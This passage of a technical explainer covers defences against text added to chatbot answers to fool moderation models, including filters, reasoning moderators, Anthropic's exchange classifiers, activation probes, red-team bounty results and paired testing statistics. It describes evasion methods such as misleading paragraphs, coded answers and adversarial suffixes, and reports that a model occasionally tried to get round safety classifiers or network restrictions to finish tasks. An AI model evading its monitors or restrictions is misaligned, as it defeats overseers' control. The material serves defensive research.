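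A language model can do the filtering instead. One such model, DataFilter, reads the user's instruction along with outside data and removes whatever looks injected. Copty and colleagues report that DataFilter protected agents in 78 percent of cases, and that their own filter, which also receives a profile of the agent's purpose, did so in 85 percent.

Filters that look for instructions in the text have no reason to remove an ordinary paragraph about gardening, even if it was added to mislead the moderation model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that commands have recognisable wording but misleading content doesn't, and recommends comparing the verdicts of several models to detect misleading content. That only helps if the models make different mistakes.

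Li, Xu and colleagues measured broader methods in the same translation test. Re-tokenization, which splits the text into different tokens without changing its characters, reduced the attack success rate from about 60 to 17 percent but preserved only 30 percent of the judges' normal scoring. A filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability let 28 percent of attacks succeed and accepted only 43 percent of normal answers.

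The best compromise was a second language model that looked for attacks, an idea the researchers credit to the 2022 post by Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman. With this detector, 27 percent of attacks still succeeded, and it accepted 67 percent of normal answers. A public chatbot could not withhold a third of its harmless answers, though a better-trained detector might reject fewer of them.

### Sending the version that was checked

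If the software changes an answer before moderation, the user must receive the changed version. Suppose the chatbot writes an explanation of a crime with a misleading paragraph below it. A rewriting model removes the paragraph but also makes the explanation vague. The moderation model correctly passes the vague version. If the software then sends the original, the user gets the full explanation, which the moderation model never checked.

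Checking both the original answer and the rewritten one does not solve this. The misleading paragraph may get the original past the moderation model, and the rewriting may make the other version harmless, so both can pass while the original is still dangerous. In this case, only the rewritten answer is safe to send.

The check also has to come after the last change to the answer, because removing text can make it harmful. For example, the bleach-and-ammonia answer becomes dangerous advice without its warning. If the website hides some characters or displays them differently, the moderation model should receive the text as the user will see it.

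Re-tokenization avoids the difficulty because it leaves the characters unchanged. Other kinds of rewriting affect every user. A cybersecurity lesson that quotes an injected instruction would lose its example, and a paraphrase could break computer code or change a dose. Operators who can't accept this could use the filter only to detect suspicious text, and withhold any flagged answer or send it to a person.

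### Moderation models that reason first

A moderation model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict may detect that part of the answer is addressed to the moderator. It could then ignore that part and judge the rest. But the misleading text can also influence the reasoning, because the model reads the text first.

Developers use worked examples to teach moderation models to reason. GuardReasoner's training set has 127,000 examples, with 460,000 reasoning steps taken from GPT-4o, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

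*Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) reports that this training helps. Among moderation models with the same starting model and training examples, those that reasoned did better, particularly on difficult test sets. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety in Large Reasoning Models*, describe experiments in which attacks using injected instructions succeeded less often as models were given more computing power for reasoning, although openly available reasoning models were still vulnerable.

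Na found no such benefit in a similar comparison. A small Llama model had an average F1 of 81.35 when it reasoned first and 81.42 when it gave only the label. Na then had a reasoning model rewrite its reasoning several times for each text, and the majority verdict differed from the original on only 5 percent of them. The model's internal confidence that a text was harmful was also about the same early in the reasoning as at the verdict. This suggests that in most cases the verdict was effectively set before the model wrote its explanation.

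The two papers used different reasoning examples and different models, which could explain the disagreement. Na also suggests that current test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help. Text that contains both a harmful passage and a misleading instruction is arguably harder to judge, but Na did not test any.

Reasoning may even be a disadvantage at the strict thresholds that operators prefer. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that turning reasoning on improves a model's overall accuracy but can reduce the share of harmful texts it catches when few false positives are acceptable. Na found that, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, LeanGuard caught 44.8 percent of harmful texts and the reasoning model only 10.1 percent. The reasoning model's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so no threshold could separate its confident mistakes from its correct verdicts.

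In the tests by Li, Xu and colleagues, judges with stronger reasoning did not consistently resist added text better. Averaged over seven kinds of attack, 83 percent of attempts raised GPT-5's scores and 92 percent raised those of gpt-oss-120B, an open reasoning model. The lowest rate was 62 percent, for JudgeLM-13B, which doesn't reason before scoring. But GPT-5's scores rose by only about 1.2 points out of 10 on average, compared with 2.6 for gpt-oss-120B. An output moderation model as resistant as GPT-5 might still withhold most clearly harmful answers, since a small change in score matters only near the threshold.

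Reasoning also takes time. Na estimates that it requires about 100 times as much computation as LeanGuard. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces LR-Guard to reduce this computation by keeping the intermediate steps as internal numbers instead of writing them out. LR-Guard beat the written-reasoning model it learned from in six of nine comparisons on prompts. It needs less computation, but its internal steps still depend on everything in the answer.

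Wang and colleagues describe attacks that make a reasoning model stop thinking too early or continue far too long. Unusually short reasoning can be a warning sign, and if the moderation model runs out of time without reaching a verdict, the software should withhold the chatbot's answer.

To save computing power, an operator might use the reasoning model only on answers that a fast classifier has flagged, as OpenAI does in some areas. Text that misleads the classifier then keeps the answer from reaching the reasoning model. Having the reasoning model also check a random sample of unflagged answers would reveal some of these misses, but usually only after the user had read the answer.

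## Judging the answer together with the conversation and the chatbot's activations

An exchange classifier reads the answer and the conversation together. A paragraph about gardening at the end of an answer about chemistry looks odd, and the answer alone doesn't explain it, but the conversation often shows that the user asked for it. Anthropic based Constitutional Classifiers++, its successor to the 2025 system, on an exchange classifier and later added a probe that reads the chatbot's activations.

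### Why Anthropic stopped judging answers alone

Disguised answers prompted the change, after Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2025 design further and found two weaknesses. Users could break a harmful request into pieces, scatter them through harmless material and have the chatbot reassemble them, so the input classifier never received the request in one piece. Users could also have the chatbot write its answer in coded language that only made sense alongside the prompt.

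Both tricks made the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 percent under one attack of this kind and 32.3 percent under another. Added text probably reduces capability less, since the chatbot can still write the harmful part in plain language. The drop in quality that makes disguised answers less useful therefore offers little protection against added text.

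The exchange classifier replaces the input classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes, each time in the context of the whole conversation. The software saves the computation already done on the prompt, which keeps the repeated checks from using too much compute. Anthropic's existing input classifiers did this job well without special training, so the researchers used one of them and dropped the output-only classifier.

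The main advantage against added text is that nothing in the answer can remove evidence from the prompt. If the user asked for a dangerous procedure in plain words, that question is still there however reassuring the end of the answer sounds, and so is the request for the added text. But asking for a paragraph about gardening isn't harmful in itself, and the classifier's training labels record whether an exchange is harmful, not whether someone tried to mislead the classifier. The classifier would have to learn from its examples that such requests often accompany harmful answers.

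### The user can address the classifier again

The disadvantage of an exchange classifier is that the user writes much of what it reads. The argument for an isolated output check was that the user could reach the moderation model only through the chatbot's answer. With an exchange classifier, the user can put misleading text in the prompt, and the chatbot doesn't have to reproduce it. In the earlier invented example, this raises the chance of success from 6 to 12 percent, assuming the text works equally well from the prompt.

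Users could already address the 2025 system's input classifier, because it also read the prompt. The new design drops that system's other classifier, the only one they could not address.

Text in the prompt can affect a verdict on the answer, as She and colleagues found with Wikipedia passages. Prompts can also be much longer than answers. In the sample of exchanges that Anthropic used to estimate the 2025 system's running costs, the answer would have been about 3 percent of what an exchange classifier read. A language model can learn to give the answer enough weight, but developers should test it on conversations with similarly long prompts.

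An operator could also run an output-only classifier and withhold any answer that either classifier flags. Text in the answer would then have to mislead both classifiers, and text in the prompt could affect only the one that reads the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues mention this option but chose the simpler design. The combination would need more computation and would withhold every harmless answer that either classifier wrongly flagged.

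### Thirteen serious vulnerabilities against two

Anthropic compared the designs by paying outsiders to attack them. Participants looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

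Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. That is 0.0187 and 0.0089 per thousand queries, so the exchange classifier's rate was a little under half that of the other system. Four of the 13 methods worked on all eight questions, and participants reported that these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one method worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

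These counts are too small to establish the size of the improvement, or even that there was one. The exchange classifier received about a quarter of all the queries. If the two systems had been equally easy to break, there would have been about a 25 percent chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier. Even this estimate assumes that the discoveries were independent, but a participant who finds one method can often adapt it into another.

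The systems also guarded different chatbots, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. But it could have affected the result in either direction, since a newer chatbot might refuse more often or might write better answers when an attack succeeds.

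The two systems also differ in model size, which may matter more. The older system used a small internal model to check outputs. The exchange classifier was built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, so it needed about 50 percent more computation than the system it replaced. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the more capable model rather than from including the conversation. The study did not test a larger output-only classifier as a control.

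### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, the researchers split the work between two exchange classifiers. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm from the small classifier only adds some computation, so the operator can set that classifier's threshold low.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10 percent of traffic reaches the second stage. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

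0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

so the first stage accounts for about 77 percent of the bill. With newer models and more efficient software, the whole system needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier.

In a cascade like this, a harmful answer gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose the first stage catches 98 percent of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95 percent of those it receives. Together they catch 93.1 percent, whereas the second stage alone would catch 95 percent if it kept that rate on all traffic. The first-stage threshold has to be low enough to keep this loss small. Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the small classifier flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal tests.

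Participants found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None worked on all eight questions. In an abstract for ICLR, a machine learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues describe this two-stage system as ready for production and cite that result. But according to a footnote in the full paper, expert testers outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The reward programme had therefore missed a weakness that a more skilled group could find, and it may have missed similar weaknesses in any later system tested only that way.

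### How an activation probe works

As a chatbot processes each token, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up. If h_t is the list for token t, w the weights and c a constant, then

z_t = w·h_t + c

The probe converts z_t to a score between 0 and 1 the same way as the classification layer described earlier, but it uses activations from the chatbot writing the answer instead of a separate moderation model. Anthropic's probe joins the activations from all layers into one long list, and it performed worse with fewer layers.

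The chatbot produces its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In Cunningham and colleagues' example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

A single token can have misleading activations, so the researchers smooth the results. In training, they replace each z_t with the average over the latest 16 tokens:

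s_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens have a value of −2 and one has a value of 8. That one token alone would score above 0.999, but the average is −1.375, which gives a score of 0.20. If all sixteen tokens have a value of 2, the score is 0.88. The probe therefore responds to sustained evidence of harm. In live use, a running average replaces the 16-token window so that the software has to store only one number.

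The window is short, so 400 harmless tokens at the start of an answer cannot dilute a harmful passage as they would in an average over the whole text. But they can still change the activations of every later token.

### Training on the most suspicious moment

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would again raise the score during a harmless opening that often leads to harm. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious. Let d be 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, let p_t be the score calculated from s_t, and let B be the binary cross-entropy used for the 2025 classifier. The loss is

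loss = v_1 B(d, p_1) + v_2 B(d, p_2) + … + v_T B(d, p_T)

where each weight is

v_t = e^(s_t/τ) / (e^(s_1/τ) + … + e^(s_T/τ))

For simplicity, this description leaves out the special treatment of the first 15 tokens, which don't yet have a full window behind them. The weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly they favour the highest values, and the researchers set it to 1.

For example, if an exchange has three positions, where s is −2, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average of the three penalties.

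| True label | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 1.10 | 3.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has detected the harm by the third position, and the weighted loss barely penalises the low scores before it. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at the third position accounts for most of the loss, which is appropriate because a single flag stops the answer. In Anthropic's comparison, the weighted loss with smoothing worked better than the cumulative maximum used to train the 2025 system.

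The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, using only participants whose work had not been used to train any classifier. About 1.4 percent of the attacks succeeded against the best version of the probe, fewer than against the small first-stage classifier and slightly more than against the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the user might have read something harmful. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

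### Why the two make different mistakes

A text classifier must infer an answer's meaning from its words. A chatbot writing in coded language has to keep track of what the code stands for, so its activations may carry that meaning even when the words look harmless. A probe can use this information directly. However, the probe depends on how the chatbot interprets the conversation. If role-play leads the chatbot to interpret a dangerous request as harmless fiction, its activations may look harmless too. A separate classifier with different training won't necessarily make the same mistake.

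Anthropic has some evidence that the probe and the text classifiers make different errors. When the researchers ranked the same jailbreak attempts by how suspicious each system scored them, the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other more closely than the probe's matched the larger classifier's. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly overstates every pair's performance, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

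The probe's errors are only partly independent of the text classifiers' errors. The probe was trained on the same exchanges as the text classifiers, with labels from another text classifier, so it may have learned some of that classifier's mistakes.

In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found a similar pattern for prompts. Their detector, HERALD, tracks how a chatbot's activations change from layer to layer as it reads the end of a prompt. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, the best version of HERALD had an F1 of 98.4, compared with 96.9 for the best of four ordinary moderation models. On ToxicChat, HERALD scored 74.6, above that model's 71.8 but below another's 78.9. On OpenAI's moderation test set, HERALD scored 8.4 points below the best model. Neither kind of detector was better on all three datasets, but these scores don't show how often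 the two would miss the same prompt.

### Combining the two scores

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe's value passes a low threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two results:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The system therefore uses the probe's value twice, first to decide whether to run the text classifier and again to reach the final verdict. The next table uses invented values. The text classifier runs if the probe's value is above −1, and the system withholds the answer if the combined value is above 0.

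| Harmful answer | Probe | Text classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | Withheld |
| Text classifier misled | 3 | −3 | 0.30 | Withheld |
| Text classifier badly misled | 3 | −5 | −0.60 | Sent |
| Both partly misled | 1 | −2 | −0.35 | Sent |
| Probe badly misled | −2 | Not run | None | Sent |

In the second row, the probe corrects the text classifier's mistake. In the third, the text classifier's score is so far off that it outweighs the probe's, even though it has the smaller weight. The operator could instead withhold an answer when either value is above 0, which would stop the answers in the third and fourth rows. But then a false alarm from either model would be enough to block a harmless answer, including the probe's false alarms on scientific questions. No rule for combining the scores helps in the last row, because the text classifier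 never runs.

Kramár and colleagues at Google tested a different cascade for prompts about cyberattacks. They used the probe's result when its score was very low or very high, and sent the prompt to a language model only when the score fell in between. Sending about 8 percent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. This cascade saves more computation, but added text that lowers the probe's score far enough would again keep the prompt from reaching the language model.

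### Results of the final system

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, in about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that worked on all eight questions. The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, with computation shown relative to the first system.

| System | Chatbot guarded | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand | Computation | Live traffic refused |
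|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in computation. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the text classifier, which therefore used about 0.055 per exchange in the units above, roughly an eighth of the 0.43 for the previous system. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, gives the total as about 1 percent of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

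The gain in robustness is much less certain. Testers found only one vulnerability, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, and includes the rates of all three earlier systems. Even if the true rate had equalled the first system's, testers would have found one vulnerability or none in about 12 percent of tests this size. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made attacks easier to develop, so they don't explain the lower rate.

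The 0.05 percent flag rate is the share of queries the classifiers would have refused in a month-long trial on live traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. It includes any harmful queries in the traffic, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic describes it as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent reported for the 2025 system. But the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent, which would make the drop about a third. Both simpler exchange systems refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

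### What this implies for added text

None of these tests measured the effect of added text on its own. Participants could use any technique, and the researchers did not score the same harmful answer with and without added text around it. Any claim that a probe resists added text is therefore inferred from how probes work and how the whole system performed.

This approach should resist added text to some extent. A linear probe has fixed weights and can't follow instructions, so text telling it to call an answer safe has no direct effect. The chatbot also processes the user's request, so its activations while it writes a reassuring paragraph may reflect the reason for that paragraph. As in the 2025 system, text that comes after a flag can't undo it. Anthropic says in its summary that probes are "harder to fool" because manipulating a model's internal representations is much more difficult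 than manipulating its final output.

That argument is weaker for text the chatbot reads before the harmful passage. Each token's activations depend on everything before it, including the prompt and any opening the user has asked for. A jailbreak works by changing how the chatbot processes a request, so the activations during a successful one are unusual. The probe may still detect the harm from them, but its training may not have covered such conditions. An adversarial suffix also acts by changing activations. Users of a commercial chatbot can't see these directly, which makes it harder to design a suffix that misleads the probe, though they can still learn from which attempts the system blocks.

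Kramár and colleagues at Google found that their methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks adapted to the defence, even though their best probes roughly matched the accuracy of much more expensive language models on ordinary tests. They studied prompts about cyberattacks and left probes on answers for future work, so they did not test text added to answers.

### What Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe

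A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes a cyberattack defence with the same structure as the final research system. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a trained language model. The system then combines the two verdicts. For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists real-time classifiers among the protections but gives less detail.

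The card also describes a cybersecurity rule that depends on context. Claude Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. An answer that describes a flaw might not reveal which kind of file the user supplied, so a classifier that reads only the answer could have trouble applying this rule.

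Anthropic trained these classifiers partly on attacks generated by automated testers. It then tested them by giving an attacking model up to 400 calls to the protected chatbot on each task. The attacking model could detect when it had been blocked, return to an earlier point and try again, so this was a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. Anthropic reports a very low success rate. Among the outside testers, Trajectory Labs completed one task in about 100 hours, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely, and 10a Labs completed none in about 16 hours. These tests covered complete attacks and did not measure the effect of added text separately.

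The same card reports that, while Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 5, monitoring occasionally caught the model itself trying to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish a user's task. These and some rarer incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs. If a chatbot ever added misleading text to an answer on its own initiative, the conversation would contain no request for it, and an exchange classifier would lose one of its advantages.

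Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, says that the model's cyber safeguards enforce the same policy as those on Opus 5. Anthropic temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false positives.

Live systems can block far more than the 0.05 percent in the research trial. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, and its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says they were triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and these safeguards cover more subjects. By November, Fable 5.2 had about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026),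 and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

When the classifiers block a request to Fable, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers it, so the user doesn't just get a refusal. A false positive therefore inconveniences the user less, which lets Anthropic use a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model without Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

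Anthropic also has Claude assess many of its own conversations just after it answers. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that, on Fable 5, these assessments identified 78 percent of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. Unlike a linear probe, Claude follows instructions and has just read everything the user wrote, so it is exposed to prompt injection. Anthropic concedes that the assessments may miss harmful activity when users try to avoid detection. It uses them only to select conversations for later review, and leaves blocking to the real-time classifiers.

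## Testing and operating the defence

A developer can measure the effect of added text with a paired test, in which the moderation model scores the same answers with and without the text. People first label each answer harmful or harmless. The added text doesn't change the answer itself, so the label still applies and the developer only has to count the verdicts that change.

### Setting up the pairs

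The invented counts below are for 300 harmful answers.

| | Flagged with added text | Missed with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged alone | 252 | 18 |
| Missed alone | 3 | 27 |

The model missed 30 answers alone and 45 with added text, so its false negative rate rose from 10 to 15 percent. If the developer had used a different set of 300 answers for each condition, the standard error of that five-point difference would be about 2.7 points, and chance could explain it. Using the same answers in both conditions reduces the standard error to 1.5 points, because the 279 answers that got the same verdict twice no longer add noise. If the text had no effect, the 21 verdicts that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as the observed 18 to 3 would occur about 0.15 percent of the time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift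 in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which paired analysis was several times more powerful than comparing averages.

Some verdicts change even when the answer doesn't, so the developer should also score unchanged answers twice. The same paper uses a "null test" of this kind, and the method it builds on also had positive controls, which are cases with a known effect. WildGuard could serve as a positive control here, because it missed all 50 harmful answers after Eiras and colleagues added harmless text to them. If a test with similar text shows no effect on WildGuard, the test is probably faulty.

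The harmless answers need the same additions. Otherwise, a model that flagged every answer with odd text around it would get a perfect result.

The developer should also vary the position and length of the text and report each combination separately. ShieldGemma missed fewer harmful answers with text after them and far more with text on both sides, and an average would partly hide this. But three positions, four lengths and five kinds of text make 60 combinations. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about three of them would seem to have an effect even if none did. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for comparing evaluation results that corrects for this across every comparison, including those a developer might prefer not to report. Under one of its methods, the most extreme of 60 results would need a probability below about 0.08 percent to count as significant, so the 18-to-3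 split would not be enough.

The developer should keep some kinds of added text out of the training data and use them only for testing. If the developer splits examples at random, close variants of the same text end up in both training and testing, and the model can pass by recognising them. Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text transformations absent from the training examples. A developer testing a defence against added text could similarly keep every false claim of prior approval, for example, out of the training data.

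Changes of style can alter verdicts without anyone trying to mislead the model, which makes them a useful comparison. When Eiras and colleagues had answers rewritten as formal news, the HarmBench judge's false negative rate doubled from 12 to 24 percent, although human labels for the rewritten answers matched those for the originals 99 percent of the time. Rewriting the answers as bullet points changed no judge's rate by more than two percentage points. Rewriting can alter the content, so rewritten answers need new human labels, preferably from people who haven't seen the old ones.

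A moderation model should be tested on answers from the chatbot it will moderate. Liu and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on answers from ten chatbots, and its F1 ranged from 60.0 to 91.2. Part of that range may come from differences in the proportion of each chatbot's answers that were harmful, because F1 depends on that proportion. Even so, a good result on a public collection of answers may not carry over to another chatbot's answers.

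### What no changes in 300 pairs would mean

Suppose the model flags 300 harmful answers alone and still flags all of them with one kind of added text. If r is the true share of verdicts that this text would change, the chance of seeing no changes in n independent pairs is (1 − r)^n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use this to find the highest rate reasonably consistent with seeing no events in a medical trial. With 95 percent confidence, the upper bound is

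r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 pairs, this gives 0.99 percent. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, describes a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases.

| Independent pairs with no changes | 95 percent upper bound |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

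A single change in 300 pairs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent. Only answers that the model flags alone belong in this count.

The bound applies only to the kind of text tested and to answers like those in the sample. A result for harmless paragraphs doesn't apply to adversarial suffixes. If the 300 pairs consist of 50 for each of six kinds of text, the bound for each kind is 5.8 percent.

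The pairs must also be independent. Ten versions of the added text around each of 30 answers make 300 pairs, but a model that easily recognises one answer will probably flag all ten versions of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* and *evalci* both handle such groups by resampling whole groups instead of single results. This can't produce a margin of error when no verdicts change, because every resample also contains no changes. The developer can instead count each answer once, as changed if any of its ten versions changed the verdict. With 30 answers and no changes, the bound is 9.5 percent.

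### Testing the whole system against people who adapt

A paired test starts with the added text already in the answer, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbot would write that text. It also can't reveal a software fault like the one that let up to 128 tokens through after a flag. To check for both, testers have to send requests to the deployed system and record what reaches the user.

Testers also need to change their approach after each failure. The statistical bound assumes that the pairs are a random sample, but an attacker looks for the exceptions. Even if added text changes only 1 percent of verdicts, an attacker who keeps trying may find a case that works. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up fitting the defence to a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular testing by people as well.

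Testers need to count attempts carefully because the vulnerability rate depends on that number. Some people in Anthropic's reward programme may have used their free access for other purposes, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from participants whose refusal rate was above 5 percent. Including everyone's queries would have made the system look safer than it was.

### When added text misleads the grader

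In a test of a whole system, the chatbot writes thousands of new answers, usually too many for people to label, so developers use a safety judge to decide which are harmful. But text that misleads the moderation model may also mislead this judge. If it does, the test records a successful attack as a failure, and the defence looks better than it is.

Refusals are a likely source of this error. In their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues did not count a jailbreak as successful if a language model classified the answer as a refusal. This check is sensible for ordinary answers, but it might wrongly exclude a harmful answer with refusal-like text attached, as in the test that defeated WildGuard.

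Testers usually know what text they asked the chatbot to add, so they can remove it before grading. This works less well if the chatbot has reworded the text or mixed it into the answer. People should then label a random sample that includes answers the judge marked safe, since labelling only those it marked harmful can't uncover the harmful answers it missed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how unreliable safety judges can be in such tests. The researchers ran five published attacks, including simply making the harmful request directly, on four open chatbots, using 100 harmful requests. They labelled 2,370 of the answers themselves and paid outside labellers for another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The labels used a five-point scale, with 3 or more meaning harmful. A check of 90 of the outside labellers' assignments found 95 percent agreement on whether the answer was harmful.

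StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, had first rated all of these answers harmful. People agreed on only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, and called the other 5,205 harmless. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78 percent, but its counts show that the two percentages are swapped.) These labels measure StrongREJECT's false alarms but not how many harmful answers it missed, because the researchers did not label the answers it rated safe.

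They also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge, on a balanced set of 2,746 of the labelled answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench judge, for example, judged 45 percent of one chatbot's answers to direct requests correctly, and 58 percent of another's. These figures include both kinds of error, but only on answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. StrongREJECT had therefore misjudged all the harmless ones, so they were probably harder than usual for the other judges. Llama Guard 3 was right 92 percent of the time on the 100 answers used by Eiras and colleagues, which had not been filtered in this way.

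Using several judges did not solve the problem. For some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. When all the other judges had misjudged an answer, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17 percent.

### Correcting the results

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that are right. If the reported rate is 80 percent but only a quarter of the "harmful" verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 20 percent. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. This attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, which gives the judge many chances to label a harmless answer harmful.

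The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harm that the judge missed. For added text, those misses are the greater worry. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a small set of answers labelled by people with a much larger set labelled only by a judge, and accounts for both kinds of error. Let q be the share of answers that the judge calls harmful, d the share of harmful answers it detects, and f its false positive rate. The simplest estimate of the true harmful share is then

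(q − f) / (d − f)

Suppose the judge calls 10 percent of the answers harmful and has a false positive rate of 5 percent. If it detects 90 percent of harmful answers, 5.9 percent of all answers are actually harmful. If added text reduces its detection rate to 40 percent, the same 10 percent result means that 14.3 percent are harmful. Correcting that result for precision alone would give 5.7 percent, less than half the true figure.

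The developer has to measure the judge's error rates on answers with added text, because they may be far higher than its usual rates. A small human-labelled set gives only uncertain estimates of them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) examines how to use an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a safety limit. It finds that having to estimate the judge's error rates, rather than knowing them exactly, significantly reduces the test's statistical power. In some cases, a test that uses only the human labels is more powerful.

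### False positives at a million answers a day

A refusal rate that looks negligible in a test can affect many people. The table applies four rates from Anthropic's research to a service that gives a million answers a day.

| System | Rate | Refusals per day |
|---|---|---|
| Final system with a probe | 0.05% | 500 |
| Later version of the 2025 design | 0.073% | 730 |
| 2025 system for chemical weapons | 0.38% | 3,800 |
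| 2025 methods with broader weapons rules | 1.74% | 17,400 |

The difference between 0.05 and 0.38 percent is 3,300 refusals a day, or about 1.2 million a year. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measured the two rates differently.

When harmful answers are rare, most flags are mistakes. Suppose ten of the million answers are harmful and the system catches nine. If it flags 500 answers in total, 491 of them are harmless. If each review takes five minutes, 500 flags a day require about 42 hours of work, and 3,800 require about 317.

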